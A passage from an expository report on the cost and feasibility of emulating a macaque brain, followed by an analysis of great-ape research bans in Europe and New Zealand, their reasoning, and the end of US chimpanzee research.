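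In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a whole human brain and 13 times as many as in a macaque's. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, they used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and simulated about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of natural speed. The wiring was mostly guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

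Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would require about 20 GPUs, and a human brain about 20,000. Scaling either figure by neuron count gives 1,500 to 1,800 GPUs for a macaque. Several companies and governments could provide that many today, but they could not provide the data needed to set the connections and properties of each neuron.

Other modellers start from recordings instead of wiring. They show an animal pictures or sounds, record some of its neurons, and train an artificial neural network to predict the responses. Neuroscientists sometimes call the result a digital twin. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that these networks can capture patterns that conventional equations miss, but warn that the method requires enormous datasets. They cite a survey by Mineault and colleagues, which found that the ten largest datasets in one major public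 archive hold more than 94 per cent of its single-neuron recording time. Most of the ten come from zebrafish and mice, and only one comes from macaques.

A digital twin that perfectly predicted every recorded neuron would still be a simulation, not an emulation. It would cover only those neurons, and it might not predict their responses to unfamiliar pictures.

### Darwin Monkey

In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China unveiled a neuromorphic computer called Darwin Monkey, or Wukong. The chips in a neuromorphic computer contain electronic neurons that communicate through brief spikes, roughly as biological neurons do. The university describes Darwin Monkey as the first such machine with more than two billion neurons on dedicated chips. It uses about 2,000 watts, not much more than a hairdryer. An earlier machine from the same team, Darwin Mouse, had just over 100 million.

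According to the university, the machine's number of neurons approaches that of a macaque brain. The machine has 15 servers with 64 chips each, or 960 chips, and each chip supports about 2.35 million neurons. That makes about 2.26 billion neurons, or 35 per cent of the macaque's 6.4 billion. The total is closer to that of the macaque's cortex alone, which has between 1 and 3 billion neurons.

The shortage of synapses is far greater. Each chip supports just over 100 million synapses, so the whole machine has about 96 billion, or 43 for each neuron. Both figures are minimums, so the true ratio may be closer to 50. In their model of the visual cortex, Schmidt and colleagues estimated that a neuron receives 9,500 synapses on average, ranging from 3,950 in the primary visual cortex to 14,000 in the area with the most. If every neuron in Darwin Monkey had 9,500 synapses, the machine could support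 only about 10 million neurons.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because the brain contains billions of small neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and most of these receive only a handful of connections. But even at the lowest estimate of 1 billion cortical neurons, the cortex alone would need about 9.5 trillion synapses, roughly 100 times as many as the machine has.

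Darwin Monkey's makers have used it to run a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek. They also report that it can simulate the brains of *C. elegans*, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales". Their announcement does not give the number of neurons in the macaque simulation, the source of its wiring, or any comparison with recordings from a monkey. Without these details, there is no reason to think that the simulation is closer to a real macaque brain than the 2018 model.

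Zhejiang University also presents the machine as a "high-fidelity platform for studying brain mechanisms without invasive biological experiments". A simulation could replace some experiments on monkeys if it reliably predicted their results, but researchers would first need many such experiments to build and check it. For now, Darwin Monkey is large, efficient hardware named for the approximate size of a monkey's brain. It is not a copy of a monkey, so judging it by its name or neuron count would mislead a regulator.

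### What a synaptic map would cost

No one has published a budget for a synaptic map of a macaque brain, but one for the mouse gives a starting point. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, published a detailed plan, *Scaling up connectomics*, in 2023. According to Schons's summary, imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreaders correct the mistakes of tracing software, which sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

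E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, adapted the same plan and included the cost of aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically, which it put at $400 million a year for two years.

Microscopes need more time to image more tissue, so the cost of imaging should grow with the volume of the brain. The cost of automatic tracing should too, since the software has to process every image. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and a macaque's is about 200 times as large. The cost of proofreading depends more on the number of neurons. The mouse has about 70 million (a better figure than the round 100 million given earlier) and the macaque has 6.4 billion, 91 times as many.

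| Step | Mouse | Multiplied by | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 200 | $40–60 billion |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | $800 million | 200 | $160 billion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 91 | $640 billion–$1.9 trillion |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $840 billion–$2.1 trillion |

On the same basis, the proofreading would take about 9 million person-years. To finish the imaging in five years, a laboratory would need 4,000 electron microscopes instead of 20, and the images would take up about 100 exabytes, or 100 billion gigabytes.

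Some of these figures may be too low. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years comes to about three hours per mouse neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local branches of a difficult neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. The average is presumably so much lower because the mouse has about 52 million neurons in its cerebellum and only 8.6 million in its cortex. Cortical neurons make up a larger share of the macaque's total, and their axons are longer, so the average macaque neuron would probably take more than three hours.

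But labour may cost less than the Wellcome totals imply. Zanichelli and colleagues cite "upwards of $1 billion" for proofreading a whole mouse brain, which would scale to about $91 billion for the macaque.

Better software would make a bigger difference. In 2025 researchers led by Michał Januszewski introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways to assemble a neuron's fragments, then selects the results with a plausible shape. They report that it makes proofreaders 84 times as productive on high-quality images. If it did the same for macaque tissue, proofreading would cost between $8 billion and $23 billion, less than the imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the result promising but want it confirmed on other datasets.

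Other teams are trying to avoid electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells until even synapses are large enough to see with a light microscope. E11 Bio combines this with protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels so that software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. Schons thinks these two methods, together with PATHFINDER, could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Scaling this cost by neuron count gives $9 billion for a macaque, and scaling it by brain volume gives $20 billion.

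The lowest estimate comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. It shows the cost of reconstructing a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, reconstructing all of a macaque's neurons would cost $6.4 billion.

That projection requires caution because it continues a trend set by worms, flies and fish, whose neurons are much easier to trace. Schons puts the current cost at about $100 per neuron in small animals, but at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents for proofreading alone. The price for mammals would therefore have to fall a thousandfold in about four years. A macaque's brain also has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse's, so imaging each neuron would cost more.

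The estimates range from $6 billion to $2 trillion. The highest assumes continued use of 2023 methods, which is unlikely. If automated proofreading works on primate tissue, a cost in the tens of billions of dollars seems most plausible. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that projects costing more than $10 billion would need a coalition of governments, charities and companies on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

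### Recordings from living animals

As with the worm, a wiring diagram alone would not be enough. Modellers would also have to set many of the model's values by comparing it with recordings from a living brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names the lack of such data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

The recordings of a million mouse neurons captured only two readings a second from each neuron, and a million neurons is about 0.016 per cent of the number in a macaque's brain. Schons uses a rate of 200 readings a second per neuron in his calculations for mice and humans. At that rate, recording every neuron in a macaque's brain would produce 1.3 trillion readings a second, about 640,000 times as many as in the mouse recordings.

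Brain tissue scatters light, so faster cameras would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a common form of laser microscopy can image neurons 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain, and that a newer form can reach just over a millimetre. A macaque's brain would fill a ball nearly 6 centimetres across, so most of its neurons are far too deep for either method. Electrodes can go deeper and detect every spike, but even the best probes record only a few thousand neurons at once, and each probe damages the tissue it passes through.

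Ideally, the recordings and the wiring would come from the same animal. A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia has tried this with a larval zebrafish. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in 2026 Schons described the proofreading as still under way. The fish's brain has about 100,000 neurons, and a macaque's has about 64,000 times as many.

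Schons also expects researchers to rely increasingly on inferring brain activity from the brain's structure and molecules, though he calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Even if it worked, researchers would still need some recordings from macaques to check that rules learned from flies, fish and mice also apply to primates. For the foreseeable future, any project to emulate a macaque would therefore depend on experiments on living monkeys, which require a licence in many countries.

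### A body and a test

A brain model also needs something to sense and something to move, which Zanichelli and colleagues call embodiment. Software converts events in the outside world into activity in the model's sensory neurons, and activity in its motor neurons into movement. The body can be virtual. A macaque's would need at least working eyes, hands and a face, along with internal signals such as hunger, since these shape much of what a monkey does.

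Even the fruit fly's much smaller brain is far from being emulated. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of a fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons with simulated sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies. But most of the virtual brain was silent, to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

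Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether an emulation has succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues want to test how an embodied model behaves and how it responds to controlled interference, such as switching off a group of neurons, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. They also distinguish between behaviour in familiar and new situations, and between learning over seconds and over years.

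A convincing test of a macaque emulation would compare it with the monkey it came from, on tasks that had not been used to adjust the emulation. Mapping a brain down to its synapses destroys it, so researchers would have to collect all their evidence of the monkey's habits, memories and skills beforehand.

### The macaque's place in the order of work

The State of Brain Emulation Report covers five animals in depth: the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the rhesus macaque and the marmoset only among other relevant species they were unable to cover, alongside bees, ants, cockroaches and rats. They chose animals that are common in the research they reviewed and do not claim that the list is complete, so the omission does not show that anyone has ruled out emulating a monkey.

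The plans that accompany the report also omit non-human primates. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists projects by budget, with an insect emulation at over $100 million, a mouse at over $1 billion and a human at over $10 billion. Schons gives the same order. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, then on optimistic assumptions he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much, and that the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that progress in AI will shorten the schedule much, because so many steps involve handling living or preserved tissue.

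A macaque seems a natural step between the mouse and the human, since the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's but only 13 times as many as the macaque's. On Schons's dates, that order would put an emulated macaque in the 2040s at the earliest. However, a team with the money and methods to emulate a macaque might go straight to the human brain, which is of greater medical interest and which researchers can study in donated tissue. The team would then emulate a macaque only to compare the emulation with live recordings that researchers could not ethically make in people, or because its main interest was the monkey itself.

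Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals. A model of a generic macaque brain would be a simulation, however detailed, and a rule that covered only copies of individual brains would not apply to it.

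## Great ape research bans: what they forbid and why they stop at apes

European laboratories need a licence to record from the brain of a living macaque, and many get one. They would have almost no chance of getting one for a chimpanzee. British law gives the Home Secretary no power to grant it, and EU law allows exceptions only in emergencies, which would hardly cover a brain-mapping project. These bans are the nearest precedent for a society giving up brain research because of the animal it uses. How far the precedent applies depends on the wording of the laws and the reasons legislators gave for them.

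### Six bans and their dates

| Place | Date | Animals | Prohibition | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Policy from 6 November 1997, law from 1 January 2013 | Great apes | Licences for procedures | None |
| New Zealand | Passed October 1999, in force 1 January 2000 | Great apes | Research, testing and teaching without special approval | Work in the interests of the ape or its species |
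| Netherlands | Usually given as 2002 or 2003 | Great apes | Experiments | Since 2013, no wider than the EU's |
| Sweden | Usually given as 2003 | Great apes at least | Experiments | Since 2013, no wider than the EU's |
| Austria | Passed December 2005, in force 1 January 2006 | Great apes and gibbons | All animal experiments | None |
| European Union | Adopted September 2010, applied from 1 January 2013 | Great apes | Use in procedures | Survival of the species, or an unexpected outbreak of serious disease in humans |

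The Dutch and Swedish dates are less certain than the others. Both countries belong to the European Union, so they have had to apply at least the EU's ban since 2013, whatever their earlier rules were.

Published dates disagree most for the British ban. Speaking of Research's *Animal Research Regulations in the UK* gives 1986, the year of the Act that still governs animal experiments in Britain. That date can't be right, because Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that a Home Office minister said in 1995 that the government had no plans to ban research on chimpanzees and would consider any application under the Act's normal rules. He added that nobody had yet used chimpanzees under the Act, which may explain the 1986 date. Understanding Animal Research's *UK animal research regulation* dates the ban to 6 November 1997. A 2002 ministerial answer in Hansard supports this date,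 recording that the government placed the document setting out its new policy in the parliamentary libraries that day.

The 1997 ban was a licensing decision that a later government could have reversed without a vote. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* turned it into law. Since the start of 2013, the Home Secretary "must not grant a project licence" for procedures on great apes, and the clause contains no exceptions.

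Elsewhere, most of the confusion is between the date a law passed and the date it took effect. New Zealand's parliament, for example, passed its Act on 5 October 1999, but the Act came into force in January 2000.

Austria's ban covers the most species. Apart from its starting date, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Tierversuchsgesetz geändert wird* (2005) is a single sentence forbidding animal experiments on chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons. Members of parliament had called for a ban in a resolution a year earlier, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2005). When Austria rewrote its law in 2012 to fit the new EU rules, the explanatory notes (put online by the Austrian business chamber WKO) described the existing ban on ape experiments as absolute.

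### How EU law treats apes and monkeys

*Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) covers animal research and, like any EU directive, requires each member state to write matching rules into its national law. To tell whether it forbids a particular experiment, one must check several conditions in order.

The animal must first be one that the directive covers, which under Article 1 means a live non-human vertebrate or a live cephalopod, such as an octopus.

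The work must also be a "procedure". Article 3 defines this as any invasive or non-invasive use of an animal for science or education that may cause it pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of a skilfully inserted needle. Work done under anaesthesia still counts, so implanting electrodes in a fully anaesthetised monkey is a procedure. Filming chimpanzees as they groom one another is not a procedure, and offering them touchscreen puzzles that they are free to ignore probably is not one either. The directive also exempts ordinary veterinary care, so a zoo may scan a sick gorilla's brain to treat it.

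Article 8(3) states that great apes "shall not be used in procedures", subject to one safeguard clause. The directive's definitions do not include "great apes", but EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 2010/63*, names chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Gibbons come under the weaker rules for other primates.

The European Union's safeguard clause, Article 55, lets a member state temporarily allow procedures on great apes if it has justifiable grounds for believing that action is essential to preserve the species, or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating condition in humans. The research must aim to prevent, diagnose or treat human disease, to develop or test products such as drugs, or to preserve the species. It must also be impossible to achieve that aim with another species or an alternative method.

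A government that uses the clause must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states and send them its evidence. The Commission has 30 days to put the case before a committee, and then either authorises the measure for a fixed period or requires the government to revoke it.

The permitted purposes do not include basic research, which seeks to understand how something works without aiming at a particular treatment. To get permission, a team mapping a chimpanzee's brain would therefore have to present its work as a response to an outbreak or as a way of saving chimpanzees from extinction. Dementia and depression, though terrible and common, are not unexpected outbreaks. A temporary permit would also be of little use to a project that could take decades.

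The rules for monkeys are much more permissive. Article 8(1) lets researchers use them for basic research, for preserving the species, or for work on debilitating or potentially life-threatening human conditions. Researchers must justify scientifically why only a primate will do. The directive counts a condition as debilitating if it reduces a person's normal physical or psychological ability to function, which includes many illnesses. A separate clause for monkeys in Article 55 also lets a government temporarily allow medical research on less serious human conditions.

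Macaque mapping qualifies as basic research, so it needs no medical purpose. The requirement that only a primate will do is also easy to meet for almost any question about monkeys, because nobody can learn how a macaque's brain is wired by studying a mouse. Article 8(2) is stricter about primates on the EU's list of the most endangered species, which cannot be used for basic research.

Monkeys still have more protection than most laboratory animals. From set dates, laboratories may use only monkeys born to captive-bred parents or obtained from self-sustaining colonies. As with other animals, officials must weigh each project's likely harm against its expected benefits before approving it. Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* still contained the EU's conditions for using monkeys in June 2022, after Britain had left the EU. The 2012 Regulations also require the Home Secretary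 to reassess every programme of procedures on primates afterwards, to see what it achieved and how much harm it did.

Article 2 of the directive lets member states keep stricter national rules only if those rules were in force on 9 November 2010. Austria's ban on gibbon experiments qualifies because it was nearly five years old by then. A member state that now wanted to protect monkeys as fully as apes, for example by banning experiments on macaques, could not rely on this article and would probably have to persuade the rest of the Union to change the directive.

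### New Zealand's test

New Zealand's *Animal Welfare Act 1999* allows research, testing or teaching that uses a great ape only with approval from the Director-General, the civil servant who heads the responsible ministry. For other animals, an ethics committee decides.

Brosnahan, in *New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act*, quotes the two grounds on which the Director-General may approve work on an ape. The work must be in the best interests of the individual ape, or it must be in the interests of the ape's species and its likely harm to the ape must not outweigh the benefits. The Director-General can revoke the approval if the work stops meeting this test.

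Benefit to humans is not enough to justify research under New Zealand's law. Suppose a new virus were killing both people and wild gorillas, and researchers could test a vaccine only on captive gorillas. An EU government could allow the trial to save either people or gorillas. New Zealand could allow it only if it would benefit gorillas and the harm to the animals in the trial was not too great. The British Home Secretary could not allow it for either reason.

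Almost any project to emulate a chimpanzee would fail New Zealand's test. The surgery would not be in the animal's interests, and it is hard to see how a working copy of one chimpanzee's brain would help the species. A more modest study might help the species, such as research into a brain disease spreading among wild chimpanzees.

In October 1998 the Great Ape Project, a group that campaigns for legal rights for apes, asked the parliamentary committee studying the bill to give apes rights to life, to freedom from cruel and degrading treatment, and to freedom from experimentation. The committee added the restriction on research but refused to grant basic rights, because this would have changed the bill's approach "from welfare to rights" and the public had not had a chance to debate the idea. Most of the 266 submissions the committee received did not mention great apes, and about half concerned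 docking dogs' tails.

Brosnahan, a New Zealand lawyer who wrote soon after the Act passed, thinks that campaigners and newspapers exaggerated its importance. She describes two chimpanzees, Lola and her young son Buddy, whom a Pacific circus owner bought in 1999. Samoa had refused to admit them, but he sent them there anyway, and Lola died within days. Buddy eventually reached a sanctuary in Zambia. The Act was not yet in force, but Brosnahan points out that it would not have saved them, because it restricts research on apes and not their sale to circuses.

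### A dead chimpanzee, and software built from its brain

Suppose a chimpanzee dies of old age in a zoo. The zoo gives the brain to a laboratory, which slices and scans it to map the connections between its neurons. Nobody can yet do this for a whole ape brain, but the legal position would be the same for a cubic millimetre of tissue. Years later, the laboratory uses the scan to build and run an emulation.

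The ape bans do not apply to scanning a dead ape's brain. Article 1 of the European Union directive covers only live animals. A dead chimpanzee also cannot suffer pain or distress, so slicing its brain does not meet the definition of a procedure. Article 18 requires governments to support, where appropriate, programmes for sharing the organs and tissues of killed animals. In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man". Austria added its ban to a law limited by its title to experiments on living animals, BMBWF's *Bundesgesetz vom 27. September 1989 über Versuche an lebenden Tieren* (1989).

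New Zealand's wording leaves slightly more room for argument. The Act defines an "animal" as a live member of the animal kingdom, but its definition of a "non-human hominid", its term for a great ape, omits the word "live". A lawyer might argue that research on a dead chimpanzee therefore needs the Director-General's approval. The argument would probably fail, because the test for approval depends on the ape's interests and the likely harm to it, and a dead ape cannot be harmed.

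Researchers would soon want better tissue, though, because a brain begins to deteriorate after death and a chimpanzee that dies naturally may lie undiscovered for hours. Injecting a tracing virus into a living chimpanzee's brain would be a procedure, so the bans would apply. They would also apply to implanting electrodes to collect the recordings that an emulation would need.

Read literally, the EU directive's ban on using great apes in procedures does not forbid killing a chimpanzee solely to use its brain, because the directive's definition of a procedure excludes killing an animal solely to use its organs or tissues. British law leaves a similar gap, since killing an animal by an approved humane method is not a regulated procedure. Zoo regulations, rules on endangered species and public outrage would very probably prevent such a killing, even if the research ban did not. New Zealand's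 Act is stricter because its definition of "manipulation", the interference with animals that it regulates, includes killing a captive animal in order to work on its body or tissues.

None of the bans covers brain emulations. A program is not a "live" or "living" vertebrate, and the ministers who administer these laws couldn't easily extend them to programs. The British Act lets the government extend protection to more kinds of invertebrate. New Zealand's government can add creatures to its list by order, but only if they are members of the animal kingdom. Either country would need new legislation to cover software.

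The words that describe harm would be easier to apply. If a faithful emulation of a chimpanzee could feel at all, "pain, suffering, distress" would describe what might happen to it quite well. But the laws cover only animals, so a regulator would never reach that part of the definition. Proposed rules against artificial sentience would have to answer the separate question of whether similar protections should apply to software.

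Current animal laws encourage researchers to use emulations. Article 4 of the European Union directive requires a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals "wherever possible". If an emulated monkey could answer a question as well as a real one, a laboratory would have to use the emulation, and the law would not limit what the laboratory did to it. Since 2015, New Zealand has required its ethics committees to consider how far researchers have looked into "non-sentient or non-living alternatives". Because of the word "or", a sentient emulation would still qualify as a non-living alternative. The people who wrote these rules were almost certainly thinking of cell cultures and ordinary computer models, so they had no reason to choose between "non-sentient" and "non-living".

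### The argument for protecting apes

In 2002 a member of parliament asked the British government why it had banned research on great apes. The minister replied that it was "a matter of morality", and that the apes' cognitive and behavioural qualities made it unethical to treat them as expendable (Hansard, 2002). Her list of great apes included "pygmy gorillas", presumably a mistake for bonobos, which were once known as pygmy chimpanzees.

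The EU's legislators gave a similar reason in recital 18 of the directive, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law before its articles begin. They described great apes as the closest species to humans, with "the most advanced social and behavioural skills". *Austria Bans Experiments on Great Apes* quotes Austria's science minister, Elisabeth Gehrer, as saying only that they were the animals most closely related to humans.

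With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Great apes resemble humans in their thinking and social lives more closely than any other animals do.
2. The more closely an animal resembles humans in these ways, the stronger its claim not to be used for the benefit of others.
3. In great apes, this claim is strong enough to outweigh almost anything that research could gain.
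4. In monkeys, the resemblance is weaker, and important research outweighs their claim.
5. Governments should therefore forbid procedures on great apes and license them on monkeys.

Few people dispute that apes closely resemble humans. The Great Ape Project told New Zealand's parliament that apes have self-awareness, empathy and a theory of mind (the ability to understand that others have their own thoughts). Many chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror, while macaques usually do not without special training, but this is a difference of degree. The legislators' wording does not explain why the gap between chimpanzees and macaques should matter more than the gap between macaques and mice, or between humans and chimpanzees.

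Gehrer's reason, kinship with humans, also leads to a slightly different ban from the British one. Gibbons are our closest relatives after the great apes, and Austria protects them too. Macaques come next. Kinship has no natural stopping point between apes and monkeys, so a legislator who relies on it still has to decide how distant a relative must be for experiments on it to be acceptable.

### Do monkeys have the same claim?

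Most objections are to the idea that likeness to humans strengthens an animal's claim to protection. Monkeys also feel pain. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?", not whether they could reason or talk. Peter Singer developed the point in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that equal suffering deserves equal weight whatever the species. If a drill hurts a macaque as much as it hurts a chimpanzee, the chimpanzee's ability to recognize itself in a mirror is no reason to care less about the macaque.

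Tom Regan reached a similar conclusion from a theory of rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he held that any animal with beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future has a value that nobody may override simply because others would benefit. He thought normal mammals more than a year old met this standard. In his view, then, adult macaques and laboratory rats have the same basic rights as adult chimpanzees.

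Human babies are a further difficulty for basing protection on cognition. An adult chimpanzee can plan and solve problems far better than a newborn baby can, but no one thinks this makes it more acceptable to experiment on the baby. The baby may matter because it is human, but that reason is based on species rather than cognition, and chimpanzees aren't human either. The baby's potential to develop adult abilities doesn't fully explain its protection, because some severely disabled people will never develop them and have the same protection from experiments as anyone else.

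The best defence of drawing the line at apes is that research harms animals in ways other than causing pain. Laboratories also confine them, separate them from their companions and kill them. According to Times Higher Education's *Monkey business*, David Pearson of the Great Ape Project based his case for a British ban partly on apes' ability to remember and anticipate events. An animal that can anticipate its future may lose more by being killed. Singer accepts that self-awareness and plans for the future can make killing worse, though he doesn't think they make equal pain count for more. He has also supported the Great Ape Project, so he objects to giving monkeys too little protection, not to protecting apes.

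This defence is relevant to brain mapping, which usually ends with the animal's death, but it is not enough to justify the laws. Macaques also live in groups, form lasting relationships and remember past events, so captivity and loss can harm them too. Limited understanding can also make an experience worse. A person strapped into a scanner knows that it will be over in half an hour, whereas an animal that cannot understand this may be terrified throughout. At most, differences in cognition justify requiring stronger reasons for experiments on apes, not ruling out nearly all experiments on chimpanzees while allowing them on macaques.

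The EU's reasons draw only a small moral distinction between apes and monkeys. Recital 17 of the directive cites the "genetic proximity to human beings" and "highly developed social skills" of all nonhuman primates. It also cites the difficulty of meeting their social and behavioural needs in laboratories, and the public's greater concern about primates than about any other animals. The next recital uses much the same language about apes, in the superlative. The legislators therefore accepted that monkeys have the qualities that justify protecting apes. They allowed experiments on monkeys because they considered such experiments "still necessary in biomedical research".

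Scientists' need for the animals explains why the bans stop at apes better than any difference between the minds of apes and monkeys does. When the British government announced its ban, nobody in Britain had used great apes in research since Parliament passed the 1986 Act. New Zealand had only 34 great apes, 28 chimpanzees and six orangutans, and no researcher was experimenting on them or proposing to. The animal rights group VGT reports in *Ban on experiments on apes* that Austria's last experiments on chimpanzees ended in 1999. These governments could follow their principles with almost no disruption to their scientists' work, whereas a ban on monkey experiments would have stopped work that was under way. Brosnahan doubted that New Zealand's example would persuade the United States, which had extensive biomedical research on apes at the time and later gave up experiments on chimpanzees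 by a different route.

A principle can be sound even if adopting it required little sacrifice. Pearson's campaign in Britain sought a ban while no one was using apes, so that the law would be in place if scientists later wanted them for research on BSE, or mad cow disease. Still, banning research that no one is doing shows little about what a government would do if the research were valuable. The EU's safeguard clause suggests that its commitment has limits, since a sufficiently serious epidemic could lead it to allow research on great apes again.

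Legislators could also defend the line as practical. Inspectors can tell a chimpanzee from a macaque at a glance, but they cannot measure how much each animal would mind an experiment. A law that protects a few easily identified species is simple to enforce, and the public understands it. Some supporters of the ape bans hoped they would lead to protection for other animals. Article 2 of the European Union directive has since made it harder for individual EU countries to go further, but Recital 10 sets the final goal of replacing all procedures on live animals as soon as science allows. On that view, monkeys have less protection than apes only because researchers have not yet found a substitute for them.

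## What happened to research when experiments on apes ended

The European ape bans ended very few experiments. When the European Commission proposed the EU-wide ban in November 2008, no EU laboratory had tested anything on a great ape for six years, according to Dolgin's *EU proposes great ape research ban* (2008). Austria, like Britain and New Zealand, had no ape experiments to stop, and Belgium had gone several years without any before it passed a ban in 2008.

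In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Biomedical Primate Research Centre in Rijswijk still had more than 100 chimpanzees when the government decided in 2002 to end experiments on them. It was the last European laboratory to experiment on chimpanzees. *International Bans*, a page from an American campaign to free research chimpanzees, says that the government let trials already in progress finish, and that the centre infected six young chimpanzees with hepatitis C in a final test. The centre said its chimpanzee research ended in 2004, so Dolgin's figure of six years may be about two years too long. By October 2007 the centre had sent 28 infected chimpanzees to a sanctuary, 52 healthy ones to a safari park and the rest to zoos.

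Japan stopped invasive experiments on chimpanzees without passing a law. In 2006 a pharmaceutical company agreed with primate researchers to end such experiments on its chimpanzees, and Kyoto University took over the site, which is now a sanctuary. That left the United States as the only developed country with a large chimpanzee research programme, so it is the best place to study what is lost when ape research ends.

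### How the United States stopped

American laboratories held 937 chimpanzees in 2011, and the federal government supported 612 of them. Of more than 94,000 active projects sponsored by the NIH, 53 involved chimpanzees, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). Between 2001 and 2010 the NIH sponsored 110 chimpanzee projects, 44 of them on hepatitis and only 11 in neuroscience.

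The federally funded population of research chimpanzees was also due to die out. In 1995 the NIH had stopped breeding the chimpanzees it owned or supported, and in 2007 it extended the halt indefinitely. The agency projected that this population would largely cease to exist by 2037.

A plan to save money made the issue urgent sooner. In 2010 the NIH announced that it would close the Alamogordo Primate Facility, on an air force base in New Mexico, and move its chimpanzees to a research centre in Texas. Nobody could do invasive research on the chimpanzees at Alamogordo, but they would become available for it again in Texas. Campaigners, primate experts and the state's governor objected, and three senators asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine whether research still needed chimpanzees. Members of Congress had introduced bills to ban ape experiments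 every year since 2008, but none had passed.

The Institute of Medicine, part of the Academies, reported in December 2011. Its committee had the task of judging scientific need, not ethics, but it held that the chimpanzee's closeness to humans demanded a stronger justification for using it. It proposed that the NIH support biomedical research on chimpanzees only if a study met three criteria:

1. No other suitable model exists, whether in a dish, in another animal or elsewhere.
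2. Researchers could not ethically do the study on people.
3. Doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

The committee set a looser test for behavioural research and comparative genomics. These studies had to offer insight that researchers could not get in any other way, and had to use minimally invasive methods on "acquiescent" animals, meaning ones that go along with the procedure. The animals also had to live in suitable physical and social surroundings. Research on stored samples was exempt.

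Under these criteria, a laboratory could have scanned a preserved chimpanzee brain without restriction. It could have injected tracers into a living chimpanzee's brain only if it showed that important medical advances depended on the resulting map. Basic neuroscience would have struggled to meet this test, but it was less strict than the EU's, because an American team could have cited dementia even when there was no outbreak.

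The committee applied its criteria to research then under way and found most biomedical use of chimpanzees unnecessary. It said a few antibody drugs already in development might still need testing on chimpanzees, and its members split evenly on whether chimpanzees were needed to develop a preventive hepatitis C vaccine. They also warned that research on a new disease might one day require chimpanzees again.

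The NIH accepted the criteria. In June 2013 it decided to keep only 50 chimpanzees in reserve for future research and to retire about 310 (Mohney 2015, *NIH Says It's Retiring All Research Chimpanzees*). It wound down the projects that did not meet the criteria and approved no new biomedical ones. In November 2015 its director, Francis Collins, announced that it would give up the reserve as well, citing falling demand and a change in wildlife law (NIH 2015). He told Nature that the need for such research had "essentially shrunk to zero". The agency also planned to phase out its support for chimpanzees it did not own, according to Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees*.

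### A wildlife law with a side effect

A different agency made the change in wildlife law, and for a different reason. Since 1990 the US government had classed wild chimpanzees as endangered but captive ones only as threatened, with an exemption that left US laboratories largely free to use captive chimpanzees. In 2010 a group of zoos, conservation bodies and animal welfare organisations petitioned for wild and captive chimpanzees to have the same listing.

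The same year, game ranchers and hunters made the opposite request for three species of African antelope. They wanted captive antelopes taken off the endangered list, and they cited the chimpanzee's split status as a precedent. To answer them, the government's wildlife lawyers had to work out whether the Endangered Species Act allowed split listings.

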